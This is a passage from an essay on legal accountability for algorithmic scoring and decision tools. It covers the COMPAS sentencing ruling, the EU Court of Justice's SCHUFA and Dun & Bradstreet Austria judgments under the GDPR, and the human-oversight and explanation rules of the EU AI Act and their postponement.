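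The ruling also leaves the score's role unclear. The judge didn't need COMPAS if his other reasons were enough for the sentence, and he wasn't allowed to use it to make up the difference if they weren't. The court answered that scores could help with other matters, such as whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison or what conditions to set for supervision. The first use is hard to reconcile with the rule that scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison, unless judges can let a score influence that decision without settling it.

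### When the score is the decision

European courts have approached the problem through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Where the law allows such decisions, the people affected can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An organisation might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

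In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited a company's ability to avoid answering for a decision by saying that someone else made it. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

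The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every loan application. The EU court also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing, or get one from the lender, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court solved this problem, which is almost exactly Herbert's, by making the company that had the information responsible for explaining the score.

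*SCHUFA* settles when the rules on automated decisions apply, but it doesn't require any justification. The rules apply even if a person signs the decision, as long as that person nearly always does what the score suggests. The test is how strongly people rely on the score, which may be hard for an applicant to prove. If a bank employee weighs the score against other information, Article 22 may not apply. The applicant then has a better chance of getting reasons from the employee but may lose the right to an explanation from SCHUFA.

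*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the same court decided in February 2025, concerned what that explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data in a form she could understand, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If it wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

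The court demanded an explanation of the tool, or at least of what it did with one person's data. It wanted the customer to be able to contest the result, but it didn't require the company to show that its principles were good. It also suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could be enough. Pamuk criticizes such explanations by imagining parents who learn that they could get their child back from the authorities if they moved house. They know what to do, but they can't tell whether it makes sense, and the people who run the system have gained power over how they live. A customer who learns that she would have passed with two more years at the same address is in a similar but milder position. She can stay where she is, but nobody has told her why moving house should make anyone a bad risk for €10 a month.

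### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending and medicine. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. This person must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially if the system makes recommendations for humans to decide on.

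Article 14 therefore requires that the tool be explained to its user, but it doesn't require the user to justify a decision to anyone. Herbert could know that the tool is less accurate for senior posts, that he tends to trust it too much and that he is free to overrule it, and still have no reasons to give April. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also finds that the Act divides responsibility for preventing automation bias unevenly between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters because a provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but only Herbert's employer can give him time to act on it.

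One part of Article 14 comes closer to requiring a signature. If a system identifies someone remotely by biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Those qualifications make the check more than a formality, but the verifiers only have to confirm that the system has identified the right person, not that there is a good reason to stop that person. Police and border authorities can be exempt from the requirement if the law considers it disproportionate.

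Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" if an organisation makes a decision on the basis of certain high-risk systems and it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated, so it covers decisions by a manager like Herbert, who makes up his own mind with a tool's help. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation, so Herbert's employer has to answer even if he can't.

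Article 86 clearly requires an explanation of the decision, but whether it requires any justification depends on what "main elements" means. The company could write that a tool had compared April with the other applicants, that it had not recommended her and that a manager had accepted this. All of that is true, but none of it is a claim about April that she could dispute. A court could reasonably hold that the main elements of a rejection include the grounds for it. Even then, the company would have to state its grounds but not show that they were good.

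Article 86 would probably not help the cancer patient whose doctor followed a program's advice. It applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in employment, education and credit. Medical software usually counts as high-risk under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws. The patient would have to rely on the older rule that doctors must explain a treatment and get informed consent before they begin it.

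The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed some of these rules, including Article 14. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

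It is less clear whether Article 86 has been delayed too. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal, which delayed Chapter III of the Act. That chapter includes Article 14 but not Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 stayed the same. On a literal reading, then, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Chapter III contains the rules that define them. Herbert's employer could argue that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk yet, and that April must wait until December 2027 to demand her explanation.
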